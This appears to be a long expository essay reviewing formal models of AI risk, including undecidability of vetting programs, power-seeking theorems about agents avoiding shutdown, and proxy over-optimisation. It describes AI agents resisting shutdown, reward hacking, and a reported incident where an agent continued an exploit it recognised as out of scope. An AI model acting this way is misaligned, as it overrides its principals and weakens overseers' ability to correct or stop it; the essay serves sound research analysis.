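# Theoretical and mathematical models of AI risk: what they establish and how far they can guide decisions

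## What a model of AI risk is and what it can show

A model of AI risk is a set of explicit assumptions about AI systems, the people who build and use them, and the world they act in. Researchers use mathematics or computation to derive conclusions about possible harm from these assumptions. Such models range from theorems about idealised machines to chains of estimated probabilities. People build them because the event that worries them most, a catastrophe involving AI, has never happened, so they cannot count past cases as an insurer counts house fires.

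The Reactor Safety Study, published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1975, estimated the probability of a severe reactor accident by breaking it down into smaller failures, assigning a probability to each and combining them. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) takes that study as an inspiration for work on AI but also explains where the comparison fails. Engineers can list the ways in which a reactor's parts break, but nobody has a complete list of what can go wrong in the open-ended settings where a general-purpose AI system works. Developers who sign the code of practice under the EU's AI Act already commit to modeling systemic risks with "state of the art" techniques, although experts have not agreed on what those are.

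### Terms

AI catastrophic risk is the chance that AI contributes to harm on the scale of mass death or worse. It includes existential risk, the chance that AI contributes to ending humanity or permanently ruining its prospects. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes four meanings of "risk": an unwanted event, the cause of such an event, the event's probability, and that probability multiplied by the size of the loss. A one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction is a small probability but an enormous expected loss, so people who disagree about whether the risk is "high" may be using the word "risk" differently.

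Kasirzadeh illustrates the last use with a small calculation. If a chatbot gives wrong medical advice in 1% of consultations, and the average liability claim costs $500,000, the expected cost is $5,000 per consultation. The 1% and the $500,000 are parameters, numbers that somebody must supply before the model gives a result. The calculation also assumes that every piece of wrong advice leads to a claim. This is a structural assumption, an assumption about which things matter and how they are connected. If only one wrong answer in a hundred leads to a claim, the expected cost drops to $50, and measuring the original two parameters more carefully would not have revealed the mistake.

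Structural assumptions matter just as much in models of catastrophe. Most writing on existential risk from AI assumes a single decisive event, such as a takeover by a system far more intelligent than any human. Kasirzadeh describes an alternative, accumulative path, in which smaller disruptions to markets, elections and public trust weaken society until a modest shock causes a collapse. A model of sudden takeover has no variable for the erosion of public trust, so even an accurate measurement of it would not affect the model's results.

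Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its designers or users want. Reward is the score that a training process, or an agent in a mathematical model, makes as high as it can. Designers can rarely write down what they want as a score, so they use a proxy objective, which is a measurable stand-in. For example, a company that wants to serve its customers well might train an assistant on customer ratings. If the assistant earns better ratings by promising refunds that the company never pays, the reward rises even though the service gets worse.

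An aligned system may still do damage by accident or in the hands of a malicious user, and not every misaligned system does damage. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, adds that if people work out what they intended only after the damage, almost any damage will count as "unintended" and the charge of misalignment becomes untestable. Some cases can be judged without hindsight. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, applied the term "misalignment incident" to the 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Großmann recounts that one agent had written that the exploit was outside the intended scope and that the agents should continue.

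### Four kinds of result

An impossibility proof shows that nothing fitting a certain description can exist. For example, no program can correctly judge, for every program, whether that program will do harm.

A demonstration that something can happen establishes much less. Großmann cites a 2022 paper in which Skalse and co-authors proved that increasing the score on a proxy objective can reduce the true reward, unless strong conditions hold. This result is useful because it refutes the claim that the danger cannot arise, but it does not show whether the danger arises in nearly every trained system or in hardly any.

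Claims about what happens in most cases are claims about frequency, and they depend on which cases the researcher counts. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, drew 2.2 million short programs at random and found that 1.6% of them would ever perform a forbidden operation. Among the programs whose behaviour he could settle, a trial run of 128 steps identified every one that would. But neither AI systems nor attackers write programs by drawing instructions at random, so the 1.6% is weak evidence about how often their programs would perform a forbidden operation. The theorems behind the claim that capable agents tend to seek power are also about most cases, and the cases they count are possible goals.

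Last, a model may produce a number, such as the $5,000 per consultation or the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's estimate of the probability of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI. A number is affected by errors in every parameter and structural assumption behind it, even though it looks like the most informative kind of result.

### Why no program can vet every program

The impossibility result about harm rests on the halting problem, which Alan Turing analysed in the 1930s. The problem is to determine, from a program's text and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever.

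Suppose a program D could always determine correctly whether a program stops when fed its own text. We could then write a second program, G, that takes the text of any program, runs D on it, and does the opposite of D's output: if D outputs "stops", G runs forever, and if D outputs "runs forever", G stops. When G is fed its own text, D's output about G is therefore wrong, so D cannot exist.

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) applies Turing's argument to harm. For any program T and any input, one can build a new program that runs T on that input, sealed off from the outside world, and then performs an action that harms people if T finishes. The new program does harm exactly when T stops. A checker that could determine for every program whether it does harm could therefore determine for every T whether it stops, which Turing proved impossible.

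Undecidability means that no single procedure can determine, for every program, whether it is safe. It does not by itself mean that any particular program's safety is impossible to prove. Pérez-Acle gives the example of a program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards, looks for one that is not the sum of two primes, and performs a forbidden operation if it finds one. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture, an open problem in number theory, is true. Nobody can currently certify that it is safe, but a proof of the conjecture would do so.

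Every sound checking method fails to certify some safe program. Pérez-Acle shows how to build one. The program searches for the method's certificate of the program's safety and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one. A sound method can never issue that certificate, so the program searches forever, does nothing wrong, and stays uncertified. Anyone who knows that the method is sound can see that the program is safe, but only by using a different method.

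A gatekeeper who runs a program and watches it will eventually catch any violation of a rule such as "never open the safe", but no amount of watching will clear every program that obeys the rule.

Alfonseca and colleagues concluded more broadly that containing a superintelligent machine is impossible. They assumed that such a machine can simulate any program and that its possible inputs include all the inputs such programs could take. They also defined containment strictly, as a control that blocks the machine when it would harm people and lets it act in every other case. A control that sometimes blocks a harmless action fails this definition, although most people would want it. They mentioned formal verification, the practice of proving programs correct, and its use in safety-critical work such as train scheduling. They dismissed it for superintelligence because, they argued, such machines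 would use a fully general programming language and take the state of the world as input. But a program in a fully general language may still be easy to prove safe, as in Pérez-Acle's simplest case, a two-instruction program that loads a number and returns it.

Whether a gatekeeper can work therefore depends on how much it may refuse. The theorem rules out a gatekeeper that admits every safe program and no unsafe one, but one that need only admit the programs people actually require can use a checkable list that includes all of those and nothing forbidden. Some gatekeepers already work this way. The eBPF verifier, for example, vets small extensions to an operating system's kernel, admitting the programs it can prove safe and rejecting the rest, including some that are harmless. In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues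 (2025) propose a similar approach for AI, which is to assemble systems from a finite set of operations already proven to be aligned and require every system to reach a stopping point.

Time limits also help, but checking can still take a long time. With a limit of T steps, the gatekeeper can run the program for T steps and observe what it does. Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is always right can do little better on some programs, because a program can run the checker on itself and then do the opposite of its verdict within the time left. The finite memory of real computers makes little practical difference. A machine with m bits of memory has 2<sup>m</sup> possible states, and an infallible checker needs on the order of 2<sup>m</sup> steps for some programs that fit on it, which is far too many for any computer in use.

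### One theorem and its headline

Impossibility results about AI have multiplied since 2025, and their stated conclusions are often broader than what their theorems prove. For example, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, claim that no AI system can be safe, trusted and generally intelligent at once, a conclusion that, as worded, seems to apply to AI safety as a whole.

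The definitions are narrower. A system is "safe" if it never makes a false claim, however often it answers "don't know". It is "trusted" if people assume that it is safe. It is an "artificial general intelligence" if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution, so having no chance on even one such problem disqualifies it.

The proof closely resembles Turing's. Given a system A, one can write a program that queries A about whether the program itself always terminates. If A answers yes, the program loops forever; otherwise it stops. If A makes no false claims, it cannot answer yes, so the program stops. People who trust A can therefore prove that the program terminates. Since A cannot give that answer, it is by definition not generally intelligent.

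The argument is valid on these definitions, but its conclusion is far from what the headline suggests. The definition of safety counts a system that gives flawless instructions for making a pathogen as safe and one that gets a date wrong as unsafe. The test for general intelligence is also odd, because people fail the human version of it. If Alice asserts only truths, she can't assert the sentence "Alice will never assert this sentence". That makes the sentence true, and Bob, who trusts her, can assert it, but nobody would conclude that Alice lacks human-level intelligence. Panigrahy and Sharan say they are not claiming that human reasoning is superior in general, and they grant that a system subject to their theorem might still solve a vast number of interesting problems.

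*Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2026), the peer-reviewed version, replaces "safe" with "accurate" and "artificial general intelligence" with "human-level reasoning". The new title fits the theorem much better and is less alarming. An extension of the theorem does deal with harm. It concerns an accurate and trusted system that vets programs for harmful behaviour, always finishes, and does no harm itself. For any such system, there is a program that people can prove harmless but the system cannot clear, so the limitation leads it to reject a harmless program.

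Gumbau Mezquita (2026) proves in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that no algorithm can tell, for every self-modifying system, whether its safety will survive the next modification. He concludes that safety can be certified to last only in a system whose behaviour has stopped changing, though he allows that a verifier may check one fixed system at one moment. This conclusion is false as a claim about individual systems. For example, a program could replace itself every day with a copy that knows one more prime number and contains no forbidden instruction. Its behaviour would never stop changing, yet a short induction proves that no version would ever break the rule against those instructions.

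Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, goes further and calls perfect safety through machine learning "logically impossible". Part of the argument is that the safe policies form a set of measure zero, which means roughly that a policy picked at random has no chance of being safe. But training does not pick policies at random, and members of a measure-zero set can be easy to find, as whole numbers are among the real numbers. Yao also assumes that a system counts as safe only if someone has proved that it causes no catastrophe on any possible input, a standard that few technologies in use would meet.

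### From a formal result to a decision

A formal result should influence a decision only if it meets four conditions. The derivation must be valid, which is the only one of the four that a proof establishes. The assumptions must hold for real systems. The parameters must be known well enough that the remaining uncertainty would not change the answer. And the result must bear on a choice that someone can make.

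The derivation of the halting argument is beyond dispute, but applying it to a particular system requires checking whether its assumptions hold there. Pérez-Acle proposes asking whether the AI system submits programs in a fully general language with no limit on running time, whether the rule concerns what a program does rather than how its text reads, and whether every verdict needs machine-checkable evidence. For many real arrangements, the answer to at least one of these questions is no. A time limit alone takes a system outside the original theorem and leaves only the result about how much computation is needed.

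The theorem has no parameters, but a decision based on it would require knowing how often an AI system writes programs that are hard to check. Pérez-Acle says explicitly that his random samples do not estimate this, though they suggest that ordinary programs are seldom hard to check. In his other experiments, which used programs written to defeat a particular checker, each of the seven checkers that did not run the program for its full time limit was wrong every time. Whether a real AI system's programs are more like the random samples or the ones written to defeat a checker depends on whether the system is trying to get past the checker, and we cannot learn that from a theorem about computation.

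Nobody is deciding whether to install a checker that is right about every possible program, and the lack of one cannot settle whether to build advanced AI or stop building it. As Alfonseca and colleagues observe, people already run billions of programs without a formal guarantee of safety. The theorem does bear on smaller decisions. People who write rules for AI agents can learn from it that a finite record cannot establish, for every program, that the program never does a certain thing, but can establish that a program published a signed statement before acting. Pérez-Acle recommends writing requirements that a finite record can confirm where possible, and otherwise accepting a gatekeeper that refuses some harmless programs or one that intervenes while the program runs.

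In numerical models, the arithmetic is usually trivial, and the argument is about the inputs. Jackson and colleagues report that in work on catastrophic AI risk, experts dispute both the structure of the scenarios and the key parameter values, and checking either requires special methods because such a catastrophe has never occurred. Leaving the numbers out doesn't solve the problem. A government with money for either tighter security at AI laboratories or closer monitoring of AI agents needs to know which would reduce the risk more, and it cannot rank the two using a scenario without probabilities.

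## Theorems that capable agents tend to seek power

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals, the things they want for their own sake, would find the same means useful. For example, a robot that fetches coffee and a program that searches for proofs both fail if somebody switches them off, and both could use more money and computing power. In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro conjectured that very capable machines might have an incentive to gain power for this reason. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the claim its standard form in 2012. He wrote that some means would raise an agent's chance of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. The usual examples are staying in operation, keeping one's goals unchanged and acquiring resources.

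If Bostrom is right, a designer could end up with an agent that resists control even though nobody gave it that goal. But he doesn't specify how wide the range is. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an online reference article, treats a kind of strategy as convergent if it is probably best for "most compactly describable goals", but nobody has a list of such goals to count. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) replaced such phrases with a count that a mathematician can carry out. A machine-learning conference published the paper in 2021, and most later theorems on the subject build on it.

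### Agents, rewards and power

Turner and colleagues use a Markov decision process, a standard model of repeated choice. At each step the world is in one of a finite number of states, and the agent picks an action. The probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. Each state carries a reward. The agent discounts later rewards at a rate γ between 0 and 1, so a reward t steps away counts γ<sup>t</sup> times as much as one received now. At γ = 0.5, a reward two steps away counts a quarter as much. An agent with γ close to 1 cares mostly about the long run. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy earns the highest expected total of discounted rewards. Turner and colleagues use optimal policies as their formal model of a highly intelligent agent.

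They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. Each reward function, meaning a full assignment of rewards to states, stands for one goal. Let V*(s, γ) be the total that an optimal policy earns from state s. Averaging this total over many reward functions shows how good a place s is for an agent whose goal we don't know. After two corrections the definition is:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

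Here E is the average over reward functions. The definition subtracts R(s), the reward of the current state, because the agent can't control the state it is already in. The remainder grows without limit as γ approaches 1, and the factor in front turns it into an average per step.

Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. An agent that has shut down stays in that state forever, so its POWER is 1/2, the average of one draw. An agent one step away from n final states can settle in the best of them, so its POWER is n/(n + 1), the average of the highest of n draws. This is 2/3 with two final states and 0.9 with nine.

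The agent now has a choice between two actions. One shuts it down permanently, and the other leads to an intermediate state from which it can settle in any of n final states. A patient agent cares almost only about where it ends up, so it shuts down only if shutdown has the highest reward of all n + 1 final states. If the rewards are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, each final state is equally likely to have the highest reward. Avoiding shutdown is therefore optimal with probability n/(n + 1), which is 2/3 when n = 2 and 99% when n = 99. A very impatient agent compares only the two states immediately ahead, so each action is equally likely to be optimal.

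The result depends heavily on the rewards being independent. If a goal assigns the same reward to all n states behind the door, there are only two rewards to compare, and the probability falls to 1/2 no matter how large n is.

### Counting goals

The theorems do not require independent rewards or any other particular distribution. Turner and colleagues take a reward function and consider every way of reassigning its rewards to the states. Suppose the rewards 5, 2 and 1 belong to shutdown and two final states behind the door. Of the six possible assignments, two put the 5 on shutdown and four put it behind the door, so a patient agent prefers the door in four of the six. Turner and colleagues say a comparison holds for "most" reward functions if, for any starting rewards, at least as many reassignments favour it as oppose it. A tie is enough, although under extra conditions the reverse comparison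 cannot also hold for most reward functions. The definition counts each reassignment once, but they note that some may be more likely than others in practice.

One theorem holds that states with more options have more power. We can describe an agent's options by recording, for each policy, how much discounted time the agent would spend in each state. Suppose that swapping the labels of some pairs of states turns every useful record available from a small room into one available from a large room. Then the large room has at least as much POWER for most reward functions, at every discount rate. If a reward function makes the small room worth more, swapping the rewards of the paired states makes the large room worth more, because the agent can now earn from the large room whatever it could earn from the small one before. Each reassignment of rewards that favours the small room therefore has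 its own counterpart that favours the large room, so the reassignments favouring the small room can never outnumber those favouring the large one.

A companion theorem compares two actions, each leading to a region that the agent can enter only through that action. If one region contains a relabelled copy of the other, the action leading to the larger region is optimal for most reward functions. In this precise sense, keeping options open "tends" to be optimal.

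Exact symmetries of this kind are hard to find, so Turner and colleagues prove a more widely applicable result for agents that care only about their long-run average reward. For these agents, it is enough to compare where they can end up. Given any one resting state, most reward functions lead such an agent to end up elsewhere if other resting states are available. In Pac-Man, for instance, ghosts kill the player in one direction, while thousands of long-run patterns of play remain open in the others. Staying alive is therefore optimal for most reward functions that could be assigned to the game's states, even though hardly any of them resemble the game's own score.

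The same theorem implies that a robot tends not to stay forever at one particular spot on the floor. It may still pass through that spot, but it can never leave shutdown, so it has to avoid entering shutdown at all.

### When gaining power is a detour

It is not true by definition that optimal agents seek POWER, even though POWER measures how well optimal agents do. Turner and colleagues show this with a counterexample, whose numbers we can reproduce with three rooms. An agent that goes north from the start reaches room A, where it can stay or move on to room B. If it goes north-east, it reaches B directly, where it can stay or move on to room C, a dead end. The agent can end up staying in any of three rooms from A, but only two from B, so with uniform rewards and a patient agent the POWER of A is 3/4 and that of B is 2/3.

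Going north therefore gains more power, but it is optimal only if A is the best place to stay, which has probability 1/3. With probability 2/3, B or C is best, and the other action is optimal because walking through A wastes a step. The theorem about actions does not apply because the two regions overlap. Many real ways of gaining power have the same structure. For example, a company that wants to sell bread next week would have more options if it first bought a shipping line, but buying one would be a detour.

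Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others. They have no theorem about when an agent that increases its own POWER reduces another agent's. They also write that their results do not prove that a superintelligent agent would seek power.

### From optimal agents to trained ones

No real AI system acts optimally in a small world that it observes completely. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, show that the tendency does not depend on optimality. They require only that the decision procedure be retargetable, which means roughly that changing its target, for example by swapping rewards, changes what it picks. For example, an agent might choose among the n + 1 final states by a noisy rule that favours high rewards but often makes mistakes. Averaged over all reassignments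 of rewards to states, it still picks shutdown only one time in n + 1, because the rule treats all states alike. This is a good answer to the objection that real agents are imperfect, but it does not address the objection that nobody picks an agent's goals by shuffling rewards.

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, take up that objection. They assume that training gives the agent a goal, expressed as a reward function, which may differ from the one its designers used. They consider only the goals under which everything the agent did in training was optimal, which they call the training-compatible goal set. Their example is CoinRun, a game in which the agent must reach a coin. In training the coin was always at the end of the level, so "get the coin" and "get to the end" fit the agent's behaviour equally well. When researchers placed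 the coin elsewhere, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Krakovna and Kramar put the trained agent in a new situation from which it cannot return to any state it saw in training, and they give it the option of shutting down. Training does not constrain the rewards of unseen states, so a goal stays compatible with training when those rewards are shuffled. One such shuffle starts with a goal that favours shutdown and swaps the shutdown reward with the reward of a state the agent can revisit forever. In this model, the agent receives the shutdown reward only once. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, settling in a state from the tenth step onwards is worth almost four times that state's reward, so the swapped goal favours staying on. If there are n such states, every goal that favours shutdown has n distinct counterparts that favour avoiding it. At least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals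 therefore lead the agent to avoid shutdown.

This is an advance because it explains how a preference against shutdown could survive training that never involved shutdown. But the theorem also requires that no reward be negative. Designers often give an agent a small penalty per step so that it finishes quickly, and an agent that learned a goal with such penalties might do best by shutting down at once.

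A more serious difficulty is the assumption that training picks a goal uniformly at random from the compatible set. CoinRun is evidence against it. By definition, the set also contains goals that reward standing still, or jumping in a corner, whenever the coin is in an unfamiliar place, and such goals vastly outnumber the two that Krakovna and Kramar describe. A uniform draw would therefore almost never produce an agent that reliably runs to the end of the level, yet training did produce one. An agent that likes to reach the end of levels may also do better if it stays switched on, but that is Bostrom's informal argument, and the figure n/(n + 1) adds nothing to it.

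### Power as a choice of lotteries

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) drops rewards and discounting. The agent moves through a finite decision tree towards one of several outcomes. It assigns each outcome a utility and maximises expected utility, the average weighted by probability. At each point it can choose from a set of lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes, and it has more power when that set is larger. Tarsney represents ignorance about the agent's goals by drawing its utilities from a distribution that treats all outcomes alike, excludes no pattern of preferences outright, and gives no weight to agents that are indifferent to everything.

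Suppose position A offers every lottery that position B offers, and some others. An agent with random goals is then more likely to choose A than B, because A is never worse and is better for some goals. If B's lotteries all lie in the interior of A's set, A allows at least a slight improvement on them in every direction. Practically every agent then chooses A, and will even accept a small risk of a bad outcome to get there. If A's set contains only a relabelled copy of B's, Tarsney proves the weaker result that the agent is at least as likely to choose A as B, and strictly more likely if the copy lies in the interior.

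Tarsney argues that a surviving agent could get much the same lottery as one that has shut down, simply by doing nothing, so survival offers everything that shutdown offers and usually more. This argument doesn't depend on counting permutations, and it works for any goal. But it assumes that survival has no drawbacks for the agent. If the agent must disobey its operator to stay on, then surviving and shutting down also differ in whether it complied, and an agent that values compliance may prefer to shut down. Tarsney recognises such preferences, but suggests that if we know nothing about an agent's goals, an aversion to power is no more likely than an attraction to it. However, developers train their systems to comply, so we do know something about those systems' goals.

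Tarsney also proves that no ranking of all positions by power can predict what agents with random goals will choose. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes and two positions. In the first position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, and the other nine are then equally likely. In the second, it can triple the weight of any one outcome, giving that outcome a probability of 3/12 and the others 1/12 each. An agent that assigns utility 0 to one disaster and 1 to everything else prefers the first position, where its expected utility is 1 rather than 11/12. An agent that assigns utility 1 to a single outcome and 0 to everything else prefers the second, where its expected utility is 1/4 rather than 1/9. Which position gives the agent more power depends on the kind of goal it has, so it can't be determined without knowing something about that goal.

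Most real choices involve trade-offs of this kind, and Tarsney concedes that convergence may therefore predict little. The exception is absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No goal in his model makes absolute power worse than another position, and nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. An agent with a good chance of getting such power would often try, unless its prospects were already very good or the attempt would greatly set back its goals. The theorems give little guidance about a world of many rival agents where none can get close to such power. Their usefulness therefore depends on a forecast of AI capabilities, which the mathematics cannot provide.

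Power in this sense also need not be power over others. In Tarsney's example, a group of friends orders a pizza, and each has absolute power over it because the others would accept any topping that person suggested.

### Useful, pursued, catastrophic

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) distinguishes three claims that are often given the same name. Goal realization is the claim that certain means would help an agent achieve many different final goals. Goal pursuit is the claim that many agents would probably pursue those means. Catastrophic goal pursuit is the claim that many agents would probably pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but it does not follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The argument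 that power-seeking AI threatens human existence, which Thorstad considers in Carlsmith's version, needs the claim of catastrophic goal pursuit.

The theorems support goal realization in the settings they describe, and goal pursuit for agents whose goals are as random as the theorems assume. Even goal realization needs more care than it usually gets. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* points out that Bostrom's argument requires an account of what it means to "promote" a goal.

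Thorstad raises three objections to using Turner and colleagues' theorems to support the catastrophic claim, developing a criticism he began in a 2024 working paper, *What power seeking theorems do not show*. One objection, which he calls premise shifting, is that the theorems concern avoiding shutdown, whereas the argument needs agents that set out to take control from humanity. Resistance to shutdown would explain why people could not stop an agent that already had such a plan, but it gives no reason to expect an agent to have one. An agent may resist shutdown, for example, to be in a better position to save the whales.

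The best reply is that shutdown matters even if no agent wants to rule anybody. Operators rely on it when every other precaution has failed, so an agent that evades it in pursuit of a slightly wrong goal has removed a safeguard against all its other faults. This is a good reason to care about the theorems. But Thorstad is right about the catastrophic claim. Evading shutdown falls far short of disempowering humanity, and to get from one to the other, somebody would have to show that an agent could not secure itself by milder means. Tarsney's result on absolute power helps only where an agent can gain such power without giving up too much.

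His Dreamland example challenges the counting itself. It replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of states that the agent can enter but never leave, where it only does harmless things such as counting sheep. If the agent can settle in 990 states in Dreamland and ten in the world outside, the reasoning that gave n/(n + 1) now implies that a patient agent enters Dreamland 99% of the time. If that is right, the shutdown problem has a remarkably easy solution. One could reply that a sophisticated agent would see the dream states as all alike, but this concedes that the number of states does not predict what the agent does.

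I take the second horn to be the right one for a defender, and it costs less than Thorstad suggests.

 

A goal about steel production gives every state in Dreamland the same score, while the states outside differ in how much steel they contain. Only the differences that the goal is about matter, and Tarsney's argument about survival already works this way. Dreamland adds no new lottery over what happens in the outside world, so an agent that cares only about that world, and can stay in it without losing anything by it, never does better by leaving. The example therefore shows that n/(n + 1) doesn't estimate anything, because n depends on how the modeller chose to divide up the world. It doesn't refute the weaker claim that staying on is useful for goals about the outside world.

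The remaining objection is that permuted values are irrelevant to a trained agent. Suppose an agent values shutdown at 3 and every other state at 2 or less. Most reassignments of those values would make it avoid shutdown, but the agent acts on the values it has. The number of such reassignments matters only if the agent could easily have ended up with one of them. Thorstad values helping an old woman across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. He would be a robber if the two values were swapped, but no small change in his upbringing would have swapped them. Adding blackmail and murder to the list increases the number of bad reassignments but doesn't make him more likely to have one.

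Krakovna and Kramar give the best reply, which is that training did not constrain the values in situations it never reached. Turner and colleagues also grant that designers try to specify good rewards, but add that it may be hard to find ones that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. The strength of this reply depends on how trained systems generalise. Thorstad expects them to generalise well, partly because GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, refused when he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research. That refusal is weak evidence of how a system will act. In the Hugging Face attack, an agent recognised that the exploit was out of scope but still urged the other agents on. Thorstad's objection shows that a share of permutations should not be read as the probability that a trained system will resist shutdown, but it does not show that this probability is low.

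### Gallow's biases and Turner's second thoughts

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow assumes that an agent's desires are random, the assumption most favourable to instrumental convergence, and still finds only modest effects. Instrumental rationality biases such an agent towards preserving its desires and towards choices that leave less to chance or give it more choices later. He finds no such bias towards survival, to which he gives no better than even odds. He also warns that if "power" means the ability to pursue one's ends without cost, then power is useful by definition, which makes the claim uninteresting. Thorstad reports that Gallow also doubts that disempowering people would keep an agent's options open, since it would leave fewer agents to interact with.

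Tarsney replies that elementary results can still be informative, because they imply that an agent would give something up or run some risk for more power. His argument about survival holds where a surviving agent could reproduce the effects of its own absence. Where survival requires a sacrifice or rules something out, Gallow's scepticism still applies. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on human override as a disadvantage to AI agents, instead derives the agent's incentive from premises about its persistence, with no distribution over goals. It concedes that a direction without a magnitude gives "an incentive, not a prediction". Even the bias towards keeping one's goals is disputed, since *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality does not require it.

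Turner has become a sharp critic of how people use his theorems. He has added a warning to his post presenting them, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, that it will probably harm readers' research intuitions unless they have absorbed his later essay, "Reward is not the optimization target". In modern training, an algorithm uses reward as a signal to adjust a system's parameters. This does not imply that the system comes to want reward or contains a reward function of any kind. If it contains none, it did not draw one from the set of permutations. *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (Turner, 2024) extends the criticism to older writing on AI risk, including Bostrom's.

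A defender can answer that a system may behave as if it maximised some reward function without storing one. This is correct but does not help much, since almost any behaviour is optimal for some reward function chosen afterwards. Retargetability offers a better answer. Turner and Tadepalli's theorem requires a procedure whose results change with its target, and a training process may be such a procedure whatever happens inside the system it produces. Researchers could test this by changing the training signal and observing the system's behaviour, but they would still need to know which training signals developers are likely to use.

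### How later papers cite the theorems

Summaries of the 2021 theorems often omit the theorems' conditions, even when the writers know them well. Krakovna and Kramar write in their introduction that existing results show that most reward functions give reinforcement-learning agents an incentive to take power-seeking actions. Turner and Tadepalli write in their abstract that in fully observable environments most reward functions have an optimal policy that seeks power. Neither sentence mentions the symmetries on which the theorems depend, or that "most" refers to a count of permutations. The three-room example is fully observable, yet the more powerful move in it is usually the wrong one.

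*The Veto Variable* goes further and calls instrumental convergence a "central empirical-theoretical result", under which sufficiently capable agents converge on a common set of sub-goals whatever they ultimately want. The theorems are not empirical, do not cover every goal, and do not establish a common set of sub-goals. Turner and colleagues prove results about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, but only conjecture that agents tend to acquire resources.

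More careful work treats convergence as a hypothesis to test. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026), which examines successive training stages of the language model OLMo-3, argues that the philosophical critiques "change the empirical burden" but do not remove the safety concern. Developers cannot use the theorems to predict how often an agent will refuse shutdown, but the theorems do give them a reason to check whether it accepts shutdown in situations unlike those it was trained on, especially when shutdown would prevent it from finishing a task.

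## Models of machines with an imperfect objective

The power-seeking theorems are about how many possible goals lead to power-seeking, but no designer would choose most possible goals. Other models start from a designer's chosen goal that is slightly wrong. Some of them show what happens to the things a proxy objective leaves out when a machine maximizes the proxy. The off-switch game instead models a machine that is uncertain about its own objective, and gives the conditions under which it would let a person stop it.

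The worry behind both is older than AI. Goodhart's law is an adage from economics that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. In AI, raising a score by exploiting a flaw in it is usually called reward hacking. In a well-known case from 2016, an agent trained on a boat-racing video game earned a high score without finishing the course.

### What the proxy leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a robot whose proxy objective covers only some of them. The person always prefers more of each attribute, but resources are limited. The robot keeps increasing its proxy objective until it reaches the highest value the resources allow.

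For example, the owner of a video site might care about watch time, w, and community well-being, c. Each is measured from an arbitrary zero, so a negative amount just means a low one, and the two can add up to at most 4. The owner's utility is −(2<sup>−w</sup> + 2<sup>−c</sup>), so each unit of a good taken away doubles the harm from having too little of it. The owner finds well-being hard to measure and tells the robot to maximise watch time.

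| Watch time (the proxy) | Community well-being | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | −1.06 |
| 2 | 2 | −0.50 |
| 4 | 0 | −1.06 |
| 6 | −2 | −4.02 |
| 10 | −6 | −64.00 |

The robot helps at first because watch time is scarce. After the second row of the table, every further gain in the proxy makes the owner worse off. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the process settles anywhere, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum. They note that this outcome need not be bad. In the table, the owner ends where she started if well-being can't fall below 0, but she ends at −64 if it can fall to −6.

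Their main theorem gives conditions under which the loss has no limit. The robot will eventually push utility below any given level, however low, if some omitted attribute can fall far enough and the feasible states above any given utility form a compact set. The second condition depends on the person's preferences and resources, and means roughly that changing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. The result holds even if the proxy omits only one attribute in a thousand.

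The proof starts from the state with the highest proxy score among all feasible states at least as good as the chosen level. From there, the robot can raise the score by lowering an omitted attribute and spending the freed resources on a counted one. Any feasible state with a higher score than the starting state must fall below the chosen level, because the starting state has the highest score of all states at or above that level.

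The result depends on this condition. If utility were w + c, the owner would value each unit of watch time gained as much as the unit of well-being lost, so she would never be worse off. Over-optimisation requires trade-offs that start out worthwhile and then become harmful, as trade-offs between most things people care about seem to do. It is much less clear that a real system would keep optimising to the end, as the model requires, or that the omitted attributes can fall low enough to matter.

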